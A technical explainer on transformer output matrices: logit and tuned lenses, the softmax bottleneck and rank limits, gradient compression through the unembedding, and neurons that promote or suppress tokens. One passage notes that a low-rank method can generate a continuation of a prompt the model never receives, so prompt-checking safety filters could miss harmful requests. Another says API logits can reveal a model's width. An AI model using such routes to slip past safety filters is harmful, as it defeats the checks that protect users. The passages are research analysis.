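The logit lens has the same limitation for whole residual stream vectors. Gu and colleagues say it assumes that each direction keeps its meaning across layers, so that the output matrix can serve as a coordinate system for all of them. Yao and colleagues more generally criticize moving a direction from one layer to another merely because both have d dimensions. Moving a direction is justified for the direct effect, because the residual connection carries the vector forward unchanged. Finding out what a layer represents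 requires a map between layers, which the tuned lens learns. In the 32B models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, the tuned lens found some of the final predictions many layers before the logit lens did. But a learned map can also find predictions that the model never makes, as Chang and Bergen warn, so neither lens gives a neutral reading.

Gu and colleagues also describe placing tokens in the residual stream using the columns of the pseudo-inverse W_U⁺ instead of the rows of W_U. Column i is (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ w_i, which is the write that comes closest to raising only token i's logit when W_U isn't centred. Park and colleagues derive the same formula, apart from centring and overall scale, from their principle about concepts. The rows of W_U can be used to measure how much a given write promotes a token, and the columns of W_U⁺ give the vector to write to promote it.

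The final layers may contain some information that W_U never converts into logits. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks models whether one thing causes another, then asks the same question with cause and effect swapped. On each run, it compares the model's yes-or-no answer with the output of a linear probe on the hidden state. It reports that models can encode the causal direction even though their answers don't express it. A lens that uses only the "Yes" and "No" logits would miss this information, and a probe trained to detect it can't show whether the model uses it.

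## The softmax bottleneck and the rank of the logits

The final vector has only as many coordinates as a single write to the residual stream, so the model cannot produce most probability distributions over the vocabulary, however good its layers are. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, stated this limit in terms of the rank of a matrix and argued that it was holding back the language models of the time.

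### The rank limit

Take N contexts and let the rows of X be the model's final vectors for them, after the last normalisation. Stacking the logits in the same way gives an N-by-V matrix

Z = X W_Uᵀ

Every row of Z is a weighted sum of the same d vectors, the columns of W_U. The rank of Z is therefore at most d, however many contexts there are. To get log-probabilities, one subtracts from each row the logarithm of its softmax denominator:

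log p_ni = z_ni − c_n, where c_n = log Σ_k exp(z_nk)

Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts a multiple of the all-ones vector from each row, which raises the rank by at most one. The matrix of log-probabilities therefore has rank at most d + 1, or 769 in GPT-2 Small.

Let A be the matrix of true log-probabilities for the same contexts, assuming that no true probability is zero. The model is right in every context exactly when its logits equal A up to a constant in each row, and adding such constants changes the rank by at most one. If d < rank(A) − 1, the model must therefore give a wrong distribution in at least one context. Better layers can't fix this, because the argument holds for any final vectors.

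The limit also has a version for a single context. Suppose some coefficients a_i add up to zero and also satisfy Σ_i a_i w_i = 0, where w_i is the unembedding vector of token i. Then, whatever the final vector is,

Σ_i a_i log p_i = 0

GPT-2 Small has at least 49,488 independent relations of this kind (V − d − 1), and its weights fix them before it reads any text. For vectors in general position, each relation involves at least 770 tokens, so it says little about any particular few. Structured vectors can have much shorter ones. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". If their vectors form a parallelogram, so that "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman", then

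p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

in every context. Such a model can't give "king" and "woman" a probability of 0.48 each and the other two 0.02 each, because the products would be 0.23 and 0.0004. In trained models the parallelograms are only approximate. The final vector can then break the equality, but only through the small mismatch between the two sides.

The logit vectors span at most d dimensions, so an outsider who recovers enough of them through an API can count the dimensions and infer the model's width (Carlini et al., 2024; Finlayson et al., 2024). According to *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a forum summary of Finlayson et al., an API leaks more information when users can see token probabilities and bias the output towards chosen tokens.

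### Which tokens can come first

For example, suppose d = 1 and the unembedding vectors of "Paris", "London" and "the" are the numbers 2, 1 and −1. The final vector x is also a single number, so the logits are 2x, x and −x. "Paris" comes first if x is positive, "the" comes first if x is negative, and all three tie at zero. "London" never comes first on its own. Its probability peaks at 0.35 when x is 0.23, where "Paris" has probability 0.44.

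A second dimension removes the problem if the vectors lie on a circle around the origin. When x points in the direction of one token's vector, that token has the highest logit, because the cosine is smaller for all the others. This works for any number of tokens. Lengthening x from zero also raises the token's probability smoothly from 1/V towards 1, and the true probability of the most likely token always lies in that range. Two dimensions are therefore enough to give the right top token its right probability, to any accuracy, which Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove as a general result. (If the final normalisation fixes the length of x, a third coordinate that W_U ignores can absorb the unused length.)

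No practical model could use this arrangement for a full vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.007 degrees apart, and x needs a length of about 130 million to raise one token's logit 1 above its neighbours'. A much shorter x is enough in high dimensions. If the token vectors are random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, an x of length 13 in the direction of one token gives that token a probability of about 0.89.

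In two dimensions, some arrangements still include a token that can never have the largest logit on its own. If the vector of a fourth token lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, it is a weighted average of them, and its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. That logit can't exceed the largest of the three. The same holds in any dimension for a token inside the convex hull of the others, the set of all their weighted averages. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens unargmaxable. A model that always outputs its top token can never produce them, though random sampling can.

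The dimension d also limits how many rankings of the whole vocabulary are possible. With two dimensions, all 6 rankings of three tokens are possible, but only 12 of the 24 rankings of four tokens are. Changing the weights changes which 12 are possible, but not how many. All rankings of V tokens become possible once d is at least V − 1.

An earlier study by Demeter and colleagues (2020) had found unargmaxable tokens in small language models, using an approximate test that ignored bias terms. For an exact answer, Grivas and colleagues look for a vector x that satisfies

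(w_i − w_t) · x + b_i − b_t < 0 for every token i other than t

where b holds the biases. A linear programme, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, either finds such an x or proves that none exists. It is slow for large vocabularies, so they first try a shortcut that starts at x = w_t. If another token comes first there, they reflect x across the boundary where that token and t tie, and repeat. Only the tokens that still haven't come first after a fixed number of steps go to the linear programme.

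They applied this test to 7 language models and 143 translation models, with widths between 256 and 1,024. None of the language models had an unargmaxable token. Thirteen of the translation models did, but the tokens were rare and mostly noise, so Grivas and colleagues don't expect them to affect translations. High dimensions probably explain why there are so few. An x that points along a token's own vector ranks that token first unless another token's vector projects further in that direction, which in high dimensions typically requires a much longer vector. But the test allows any x with entries between −100 and 100, so a token that passes may still never come first on real text.

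### Getting the likely tokens right

Getting the top token right is not always enough, since a prediction may need to divide its probability among many plausible tokens. To give m chosen tokens exact logits, x has to satisfy m linear equations, which is possible for m up to d if the tokens' unembedding vectors are linearly independent. Keeping the logits of all the other tokens low at the same time is harder.

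A rough calculation with random unit vectors in GPT-2 Small's dimensions suggests that, for any 20 tokens, some x gives them nearly all the probability. The shortest x that gives each of the 20 a logit of 20 has a length of about 90. The other 50,237 logits then scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and together those tokens get only about a thousandth of the probability. Small adjustments to the 20 logits can divide the rest among the chosen tokens in almost any proportion.

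Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove bounds of this kind in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely*. Even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to the m most likely tokens for rather large m, and their experiments with random and trained matrices support this. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. The experiments with trained matrices are the more important test, because random vectors contain no parallelograms like the one above.

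If the likely tokens come out right, the errors must be in the tail. Many text generators discard improbable tokens before sampling, which removes some of these errors from the output. Getting the likely tokens right is less reassuring when the probability is spread over thousands of tokens, as it is for the surname after "Mr", because the top few dozen then cover only a small part of it.

### Mixing several softmaxes

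Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language needs a much higher rank than d. The probability of "Korea" after "north" depends on whether the text is about international politics or American history, and they expected many such subtle dependencies to result in a high rank. They also knew of no linguistic concept corresponding to a few hundred basic meanings whose weighted sums give all the others. They acknowledged that the high rank is hard to prove, since nobody has access to the true distribution.

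Their remedy was to compute several distributions and average them:

p_i = Σ_k π_k softmax(W_U h_k)_i

A small nonlinear layer computes a separate vector h_k for each component k from the network's last hidden vector. The weights π_k also depend on the context, and all components share W_U. The logarithm of a sum is not linear in the vectors h_k, so the rank of the log-probabilities is no longer limited to d + 1.

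The words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" show how this works. One component can give "king" 0.9604, "queen" and "man" 0.0196 each, and "woman" 0.0004, which satisfies the product rule. A second component can swap the probabilities of "king" and "woman". The average of the two gives "king" and "woman" 0.48 each and the other two words 0.02 each, which a single softmax cannot produce when the four words' vectors form a parallelogram. Averaging the vectors h_k before the softmax, which Yang and colleagues tested as a control, would not help because the result is just another d-dimensional vector.

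"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" replaced the output layer of a strong LSTM model with a mixture of softmaxes and reduced the whole model from 24 million parameters to 22 million. Test perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 57.3 to 54.4. On a much larger dataset of news text, the mixture's perplexity was more than 5.6 points lower than an ordinary softmax's. The paper also reports that the mixture's log-probability matrices have a much higher rank. Still, the lower perplexity doesn't show that rank was the obstacle, because the mixture also assumes that each token depends on a hidden discrete choice, such as a topic, and this assumption may suit language regardless of rank.

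The method's main disadvantage is the amount of computation it requires. *The Quantum Shortcut* (2026) points out that using K components makes the output step take K times as much computation. In GPT-2 Small, applying W_U takes 38.6 million multiplications per position, compared with about 85 million for the weights of all the layers. Ten components would make the total nearly four times as large. Later proposals tried to raise the rank with less computation. Sigsoftmax changes the nonlinear function at the output, and Mixtape replaces the separate softmaxes with a system of gates.

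None of these alternatives replaced the single softmax. In a large model, the output step is a smaller share of the computation, so a mixture would add relatively less, but d is in the thousands, so the limit on rank is also looser. Grivas and colleagues also cite early evidence that a lower rank can be harmless. In 2013, the developers of a speech recogniser factored its output layer through fewer dimensions and cut the model's parameters by 30 to 50% without increasing its error rate.

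Some recent designs do return to several distributions, mostly for other reasons. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, mix the ordinary softmax with a distribution over tokens already in the context:

p = (1 − λ) p_softmax + λ p_copy

An attention-like score over earlier positions determines p_copy, and the model computes a new λ at each position. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, this method raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.9 points, with about 3% more computation. The paper attributes the gain mainly to the second route letting more of the training signal reach the layers, so the result isn't clear evidence that models lacked expressive power.

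*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) gives each token a code of three or four bucket numbers and predicts each number with its own small softmax. A token's log-probability is then, up to a constant for the context, a sum of three or four dot products, each with a different vector. This raises the rank limit from d to 3d or 4d, although the method's purpose is to stop the embedding matrix from growing with the vocabulary. At one billion parameters, the three-number version had 35.8% accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 30.4% for a standard model and 30.7% for a standard model with two extra layers. At 100 million parameters, however, a standard model with four extra layers did better on LAMBADA than either version of *MultiHashFormer*. The codes also make tokens share parameters, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of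 rank.

### Whether trained models reach the limit

The softmax bottleneck constrains small models most, because their widths are small compared with their vocabularies. Godey, Villemonte de la Clergerie and Sagot studied these models in *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024). *Lost in Backpropagation* describes their work as connecting the bottleneck to representation degeneration, in which output vectors crowd into a narrow cone. They found that the onset of degeneration can coincide with a drop in small models' performance, and hypothesized that training becomes unstable once the spectrum of W_U is saturated. Even if they are right, this would be a training problem and would not prove that small models cannot represent the right distributions.

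Chung and colleagues found that encoders improve with wider output vectors. They measured this improvement on other tasks after discarding the output matrix, so it can't come directly from better next-token probabilities and isn't direct evidence of the rank limit.

A more direct test compares a model's errors with the errors that a rank limit alone would cause. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) does this for Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. For a string that occurs in their training text, Izzo counts how often each token follows it. The resulting shares are the predictions that would minimise the training loss if the model could output any distribution. Izzo measures the difference between the model's predictions and these shares by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between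 two sets of probabilities. The distance is at most 0.0056 for a fifth of the strings in the sample, which is an almost perfect match, but it is large for many others.

To find out how much of this the bottleneck could explain, Izzo removed the transformer and fitted two free matrices. One holds a vector for each of roughly 84,000 strings, and the other replaces W_U. Each vector has 2,560 numbers, the same width as Pythia-2.8B. Training adjusts both matrices so that the softmax of their product matches the counted distributions as closely as possible. This low-rank fit comes far closer to the counts than any of the trained models, including the 12B model, which is twice as wide. On these strings, an output matrix of width 2,560 would allow much better predictions than the models make.

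Izzo concludes that Yang and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't hold for this sample. That is fair if the hypothesis means that a low rank must cause large errors. But the exact rank of the true matrix could still be as high as V, because tiny irregularities can raise the rank while hardly affecting the loss.

The sample is also much smaller than the model's task. Pythia makes about 300 billion predictions during training, while the fit covers only 84,000 strings and can choose a separate vector for each. The difficulty of a low-rank fit depends on the number of different distributions, and Izzo leaves open whether the fit would stay good with more of them. Izzo notes that the 84,000 strings occur about 254 billion times in the corpus, but repeated occurrences only make each distribution more precise. Many long strings also have only one continuation in the corpus, and by the circle argument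 these need hardly any dimensions.

The evidence so far suggests that the limit on expressible distributions does little harm to current models. The models do worst on frequent strings that many different tokens can follow, which is where one would expect a shortage of dimensions to matter. Yet the low-rank fit is much closer over the whole sample, so their errors probably come mostly from the layers and from training. A narrow W_U can still harm a model during training by discarding part of the error signal.

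### Low rank over longer continuations

The limit set by W_U concerns one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a low-rank pattern that extends further ahead. Their matrix has one row for each history h, a piece of text such as a prompt. It has one column for each pair of a future f, a possible continuation, and a token z that might come after it. The entry is

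(w_z − ū) · x(h, f)

where x(h, f) is the final vector after the model has read h followed by f, and ū is the mean unembedding vector. The entry is thus the centred logit of z at that point.

For a single future, the columns form an ordinary logit matrix with rank at most d. A second future gives every history a different final vector, and W_U does not require these vectors to be related to the first set. With n futures, the rank is at most n × d or the number of histories, whichever is smaller, which is no restriction when there are thousands of futures.

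In the experiments, the histories and futures are pieces of Wikipedia text, up to 10,000 of each. The full matrix would be too large to store, so Golowich and colleagues keep only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. Each future then has fewer columns than the model has dimensions, so W_U doesn't limit the rank even within one future.

They still found that matrices of much lower rank approximate the extended matrix well in a wide range of models. For OLMo-7B, the average KL divergence between approximation and model falls steadily as the rank grows from 5 to 500. The errors follow almost the same curve for matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries, so the pattern doesn't seem to be due to the matrix's size. The kth largest singular value is roughly proportional to k^−0.54. If 10,000 singular values followed this law exactly, the largest 500 would account for about three quarters of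 the sum of the matrix's squared entries, compared with little more than a twentieth in a random matrix of the same shape.

This low rank is approximate, and models acquire it through training. In OLMo-1B, it is absent at the start and emerges early in pretraining. The limit from W_U, by contrast, is exact and applies even to random weights. If the low rank were exact, the whole model would be equivalent to a simple recurrent network in which each new token applies its own linear map to a small hidden state.

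The approximate version is enough to generate a continuation of one prompt from the model's logits on unrelated prompts. Golowich and colleagues write the target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows of unrelated prompts, some of them random strings of tokens. To generate each token, they append the text generated so far to each unrelated prompt, combine the resulting logits with the same weights, and sample from the result. With OLMo-1B, the continuations were coherent, and their distributions were closer to the model's own than those of strong baselines such as earlier training checkpoints. The model never receives the target prompt during generation, so a safety filter that checks prompts for harmful requests might not detect a harmful one.

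## How the output matrix limits the training signal

During backpropagation, the transpose of W_U turns V errors, one per vocabulary token, into d numbers, and the layers learn only from those d numbers. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi argue that this step slows training even where the rank limit on predictions does no harm.

### From V errors to d numbers

At one position, let p hold the model's probabilities and let y be 1 for the true next token and 0 for all others. With LayerNorm folded into W_U, the gradients of the loss are

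gradient for the logits: g = p − y (V numbers)

gradient for the final vector x: W_Uᵀ g (d numbers)

Take "Paris", "London" and "the" again, with unembedding vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Suppose the model gives each a probability of one third, and the next token is "London". Then g is (0.33, −0.67, 0.33), and the gradient for x is (−0.33, −0.33). Subtracting either gradient once changes the logits as follows:

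| | "Paris" | "London" | "the" | New probability of "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step on the logits themselves | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0.58 |
| Step on the final vector | +0.67 | +0.67 | 0 | 0.40 |

The second step helps less because it raises "Paris" as much as "London". No change to x can move the three logits in the direction (1, −1, 1), and most of g lies along that direction. In general, g splits into two perpendicular parts. One part lies in the d-dimensional space of logit changes that W_U can produce. W_Uᵀ maps the other part to zero, so it never reaches the layers.

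### What one training step can change

The logit matrix Z = X W_Uᵀ has rank at most d both before and after a training step, so the change in Z has rank at most 2d.

The change that would reduce the loss fastest has a much higher rank. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, with one row per context. Godey and Artzi take k contexts that each have only one next token in the training data, with a different next token for each context. For example, "down-to-" might be followed only by "earth". In the k-by-k block of G for these contexts and tokens, each row has p − 1 at its own token and small positive probabilities elsewhere. If k is less than V, the negative entry is larger in magnitude than the sum of the others, so the block is invertible and G has rank at least k. Most tokens probably follow some context of this kind, so k can be close to V.

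This proves that a training step can't follow G exactly, but G's high rank may come from directions that contribute little to it. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions capture 70% of the gradient, although capturing 99.9% takes up to 30,000. A step of rank 4,096, twice the model's width of 2,048, could therefore in principle match most of G.

The limit of 2d also applies to the change over a whole training run, because that change is still the difference between two matrices of rank d. It is another form of the rank limit on predictions. An exact step along G would usually lead to logits that no model of that width can produce, so the rank argument alone doesn't distinguish a training problem from a limit on what the model can express.

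### How much of the gradient is lost

To find out how severe the loss is, Godey and Artzi computed g on 10,000 web documents for models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. The part that W_Uᵀ maps to zero had 95 to 99% of the gradient's length. They give the cosine between the gradient and its surviving part as 0.1 to 0.2 in one place and 0.1 to 0.3 in another. The wider range fits their other figures better. Because the two parts are perpendicular, the lost share f and the cosine c at a single position satisfy

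f² + c² = 1

A loss of 95% thus corresponds to a cosine of 0.31, and a loss of 99% to 0.14. The cosine is also the fraction of the original length that survives, so these losses leave 14 to 31% of the length, not 1 to 5%. In the three-token example, 94% of the length is lost and 33% survives.

These figures mostly reflect the shape of W_U. Projecting onto a random d-dimensional subspace would keep about √(d/V) of the length. In GPT-2 Small that is 12%, and the removed component would have 99.2% of the original length. Godey and Artzi's *Copy-Paste Language Models* says that trained output matrices lose about as much as random matrices of the same shape. In OLMo 2 1B, the share lost also stays nearly constant during training.

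The gradient's length is also a poor measure of how much the model has left to learn. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely and the model already gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradient is then (−0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5), depending on which token comes next. Neither is short, but they average to zero, so the model has nothing left to learn from them. Much of the gradient in ordinary text is sampling noise of this kind, which can be lost without harm.

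In GPT-2 models, when the next token is "1907" in a sentence about John Wayne's date of birth, the surviving gradient raises "1907" most, but also nearby years and unrelated fragments such as "metry". When the next token is "May", it also raises "Might" and "Must". Godey and Artzi think this dilutes precise feedback. But tokens with similar unembedding vectors always rise together, which can help as well as harm. It is reasonable to raise other years after "May 26th,", but not to raise "Might" in a date.

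They also compared the two kinds of step from the table above on trained models. For logit changes of the same length, stepping along g reduced the loss on the batch far more than stepping along the gradient for the final vectors, often by orders of magnitude. However, a step along g adjusts every logit at every position separately, which amounts to memorising the batch. A model that uses the same weights for all text can't take such steps, whatever its output matrix.

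### Whether the layers could have used the lost part

Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for the final vector x. If x changes by a small δ, the logits change by W_U δ, which is perpendicular to the lost part of the logit gradient g. So with W_U fixed, no small change to the layers can use that part to reduce the loss.

The lost part still trains W_U, whose gradient, g xᵀ, contains all of g. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) tested how much this matters by removing the lost part from the updates of W_U while leaving the gradient for the layers unchanged. This raised the validation loss of a small byte-level model from 2.26 to 2.89. Information that can't reach the layers in one step therefore changes W_U, which changes what reaches them later.

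Attempts to send the lost part to the layers directly have failed so far. Murugan tried fixed random matrices, matrices that follow the largest recent gradients, and extra routes into earlier layers, but none reliably beat ordinary backpropagation with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi tried keeping W_U close to orthogonal, penalising misaligned updates, and sending errors back through a random matrix, but all three slowed training. These failures don't rule out a better method, but they make it less likely that the layers could use the lost part as a training signal without further processing.

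The claim that W_U slows training is best understood as a comparison with models that have a different output layer. Backpropagation makes full use of the existing output layer, but a wider or otherwise different one might give the earlier layers a better gradient.

### Training with narrower output matrices

Godey and Artzi trained eight models, each with six layers of width 4,096 and about 2 billion parameters. They built each output matrix as a product AB, where A is V by r and B is r by 4,096, so its rank is at most r. They varied r from 32 to 4,096 and trained each model on about 11 billion tokens. The model with r = 4,096 matched the final loss of the model with r = 32 after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the full training run.

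| Rank r | LAMBADA perplexity | Average accuracy on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 406.6 | 42.0% |
| 128 | 73.2 | 46.3% |
| 512 | 43.3 | 49.2% |
| 1,024 | 38.1 | 50.4% |
| 2,048 | 37.6 | 50.5% |
| 4,096 | 37.3 | 50.8% |

Most of the improvement comes before r reaches 1,024, so the sixteenfold difference is weak evidence about models of ordinary width. However, the validation loss keeps falling up to the largest r.

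A smaller r also limits what the model can predict. Godey and Artzi answer that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability. But the training loss depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that occur, and 32 dimensions leave little room to separate their vectors. If the vectors of the 49,152 tokens in this vocabulary pointed in random directions, a typical token's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.65 with it in 32 dimensions, compared with 0.06 in 4,096. Even with perfect training, it would be hard to raise one token's logit without also raising its neighbours' logits.

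Murugan separated the two effects by keeping the full output matrix for predictions and for its own updates, and reducing only the rank of the signal sent back to the layers. A second set of models had an output matrix of the same reduced rank in both directions. The increases in validation loss, averaged over five runs, were:

| Model | Rank kept | Backward signal only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
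| Byte-level, d = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Byte-level, d = 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Byte-level, d = 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Subword, d = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Weakening the backward signal alone accounts for between a third and about two thirds of the damage from low-rank output matrices. The rest comes from effects unrelated to the gradient. This split is approximate, because the models with only a weakened backward signal train on a gradient that doesn't match their loss, while those with low-rank output matrices train on an exact gradient.

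The larger of Murugan's two models has 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Godey and Artzi's, and was trained on 1.23 million tokens. The proportions could be quite different in larger models. Izzo's low-rank fit matched next-token frequencies much better than trained Pythia models do. This suggests that training matters more than expressive power at a width of 2,560, but it doesn't show that W_U makes training fall short.

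### A language of repeated symbols

Godey and Artzi also designed a task that needs only two output dimensions. Each sequence in their synthetic language, SpamLang, repeats one randomly chosen symbol 64 times, so the model only has to predict the current token again. They trained transformers with d = 576 on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The models learned the task easily with small vocabularies, but as V grew, training became slower and more sensitive to the learning rate. At 131,072 symbols, none of the learning rates they tried worked.

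They point out that even in the largest vocabulary each symbol occurs about 300 times. Murugan objects that these occurrences come in blocks of 64:

41,000,000 / (64 × 131,072) ≈ 4.9 sequences per symbol

With 1,024 symbols, the figure is about 625. A larger vocabulary therefore also means fewer independent examples of each symbol. Murugan tested this effect by training a model with only an embedding and a linear output to learn a fixed random pairing of symbols. With the total number of training positions held constant, accuracy fell from 100% with sequences of length 1, which gave 128 draws per symbol, to 26.6% with sequences of length 64, which gave two.

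The objection is good, but it may not explain everything. A model has to learn random pairings one symbol at a time, but it could learn repetition as a single rule and apply it to symbols it has rarely seen. Tied matrices should make that rule easier to learn, because their direct path already favours repeating the current token. Yet Godey and Artzi found no strong difference between tied and untied models. An experiment that held the number of sequences per symbol constant while V grew would settle whether the vocabulary itself is the obstacle.

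Murugan also tested a larger vocabulary by giving a byte-level model extra output tokens that never occur in the data. The loss was almost the same with 256 outputs (2.259) as with 4,096 (2.264). This is a weak test, because the model soon gives the unused tokens almost no probability, and their entries in g are then close to zero.

### Output layers proposed in 2026

Mixtures of softmaxes and similar layers still compute everything from one final vector, so the gradient passed back to the earlier layers has only d numbers at each position. Godey and Artzi conclude that such designs don't remove the gradient bottleneck, although some might compress the gradient less harmfully. The hash-code method of Xue and colleagues also starts from a single final vector. Its three softmaxes have 10,240 outputs each, or 30,720 in total, nearly as many as the 32,000 tokens they replace.

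A newer design of this kind still lowers the loss. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, give the model two token tables, A and B. The input embedding is the average of a token's two vectors, and the output is

p = γ softmax(A x) + (1 − γ) softmax(B x)

where γ depends only on the current token. They compared it with a standard tied model in four architectures at three sizes, with one run each. The loss was lower in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.012 to 0.029 nats at 142 million parameters and by 0.006 to 0.009 in three of the four architectures at one billion. In the fourth, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its MLP weights for each token, it was 0.027 higher.

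In a separate comparison at the smallest size, onóna lowered the loss by 0.020. Compared with the tied baseline, the loss was 0.006 higher for an untied model with the same number of parameters and 0.017 higher for a mixture of two softmaxes. Extra parameters alone therefore don't seem to explain the gain. A wider gradient to the final vector can't explain it either, but more flexible predictions or the separate updates to each table could. Training ran about a third slower than the baseline.

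The copy-paste head in *Copy-Paste Language Models* gives the gradient another route. The head scores positions in the context, so its error at position t has only about t entries. In a model with 135 million parameters, this route keeps up to 85% of the gradient's length at early positions. The error also reaches the final vectors at earlier positions, because the head computes its scores from them. At 1.7 billion parameters, models with this head reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast with full attention, and twice as fast when attention covered only the last 256 tokens.

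Godey and Artzi present three tests of whether the gradient is the reason:

- They blocked the gradient from the copy head to the layers but kept the head itself. The improvement in loss shrank from 0.031 to 0.008 nats.
- They trained byte-level models with 257 outputs and d = 576, where W_U need not discard any of the gradient. The copy head brought no improvement.
- They repeated SpamLang with up to 512,000 symbols. Ordinary models fell to 34% accuracy at the largest size, while models with a copy head solved the task at every size.

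The first test shows that the layers have to adapt to the copy head, but the same would be true of almost any useful new component. The layers may be learning features for copying rather than benefiting from a less compressed gradient. The second test is better evidence, but copying a single byte also provides less information than copying a whole token. The third test can't distinguish the explanations, because a head that points to any earlier position solves SpamLang without learning anything about individual symbols.

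The models with a copy head also predict better where they give copying almost no probability, which suggests a benefit beyond copying itself. To test the gradient explanation without copying, one could add a temporary head that predicts which of a few hundred groups the next token belongs to. With fewer groups than dimensions, its output matrix could pass back the whole error. If this head sped up training as much as the copy head does, the compression in W_U would be a much more likely cause.

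## Neurons that promote and suppress tokens in the last layers

For a neuron in the last layer, the V entries of W_U w_out give its full effect on the logits per unit of activation, apart from its influence on LayerNorm's scale. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) sort neurons by how these entries are distributed, which doesn't require running the model on text.

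### Classifying a neuron from its weights

Let c_i be the centred change that one unit of activation makes to the logit of token i, and let s be the standard deviation of these changes over the vocabulary. Two statistics describe the shape of their distribution:

skew = (1/V) Σ_i (c_i / s)³

kurtosis = (1/V) Σ_i (c_i / s)⁴

A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, so it is large when a neuron changes the logits of a few tokens much more than the rest. Skew uses the cube, which keeps the sign, so it shows whether those logits go up or down. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but prediction neurons have positive skew and suppression neurons have negative skew. A partition neuron raises the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest, so its effects have high variance.

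Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and a neuron raises the logit of "1970" by 5 and leaves the other nine unchanged. Subtracting the mean change of 0.5 gives centred changes of +4.5 for "1970" and −0.5 for each of the other tokens.

| Neuron | Centred changes | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +4.5 for "1970", −0.5 for nine others | 2.25 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Suppression | −4.5 for "1970", +0.5 for nine others | 2.25 | −2.7 | 8.1 |
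| Partition | +3 for five tokens, −3 for the other five | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Kurtosis can be much higher in a real vocabulary. A neuron that raised the logits of 300 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equally and changed no others would have a kurtosis of about 166. Real neurons also change the other logits a little, which sharply lowers the kurtosis. If those changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, raising the 300 logits by 0.3 gives a kurtosis of only 3.4. The 300 logits have to rise by nearly 0.7 for the kurtosis to reach 10, the cut-off that Gurnee and colleagues use when they compare skews. The method therefore finds neurons with a strong, narrow effect but misses many with a weaker one.

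Gurnee and colleagues base their counts on cosines between w_out and the unembedding vectors instead of logit changes, so that tokens with long vectors don't dominate. Undertrained tokens can still give a neuron high kurtosis even when it promotes no meaningful set of tokens.

### The same neurons in separate training runs

Gurnee and colleagues expected that neurons which reappear in separate training runs would be the easiest to interpret. They used five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, which differ only in the random seed, and recorded activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlate with it best. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation arises by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of a layer's neurons:

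excess correlation = average over four models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualify. The share is about the same in Pythia 160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons are mostly inactive and occasionally activate strongly, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing.

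In the later layers, almost all universal neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. One promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which in text are usually years. Another suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't, which affects whether the next token starts a new word. Other neurons act on second-person pronouns or single digits.

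Gurnee and colleagues computed the same statistics for every neuron in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, universal or not. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the model onwards, but at the very end suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them. The pattern is nearly identical across seeds. It also appears in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so tied embeddings aren't the cause.

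Some of the increase with depth may come from the method, because W_U w_out omits the effects that early neurons have through later layers. But that wouldn't explain why the skew turns negative in the last layers. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues claim that MLPs build predictions by promoting concepts. This result refines their claim, since late MLPs evidently suppress concepts too.

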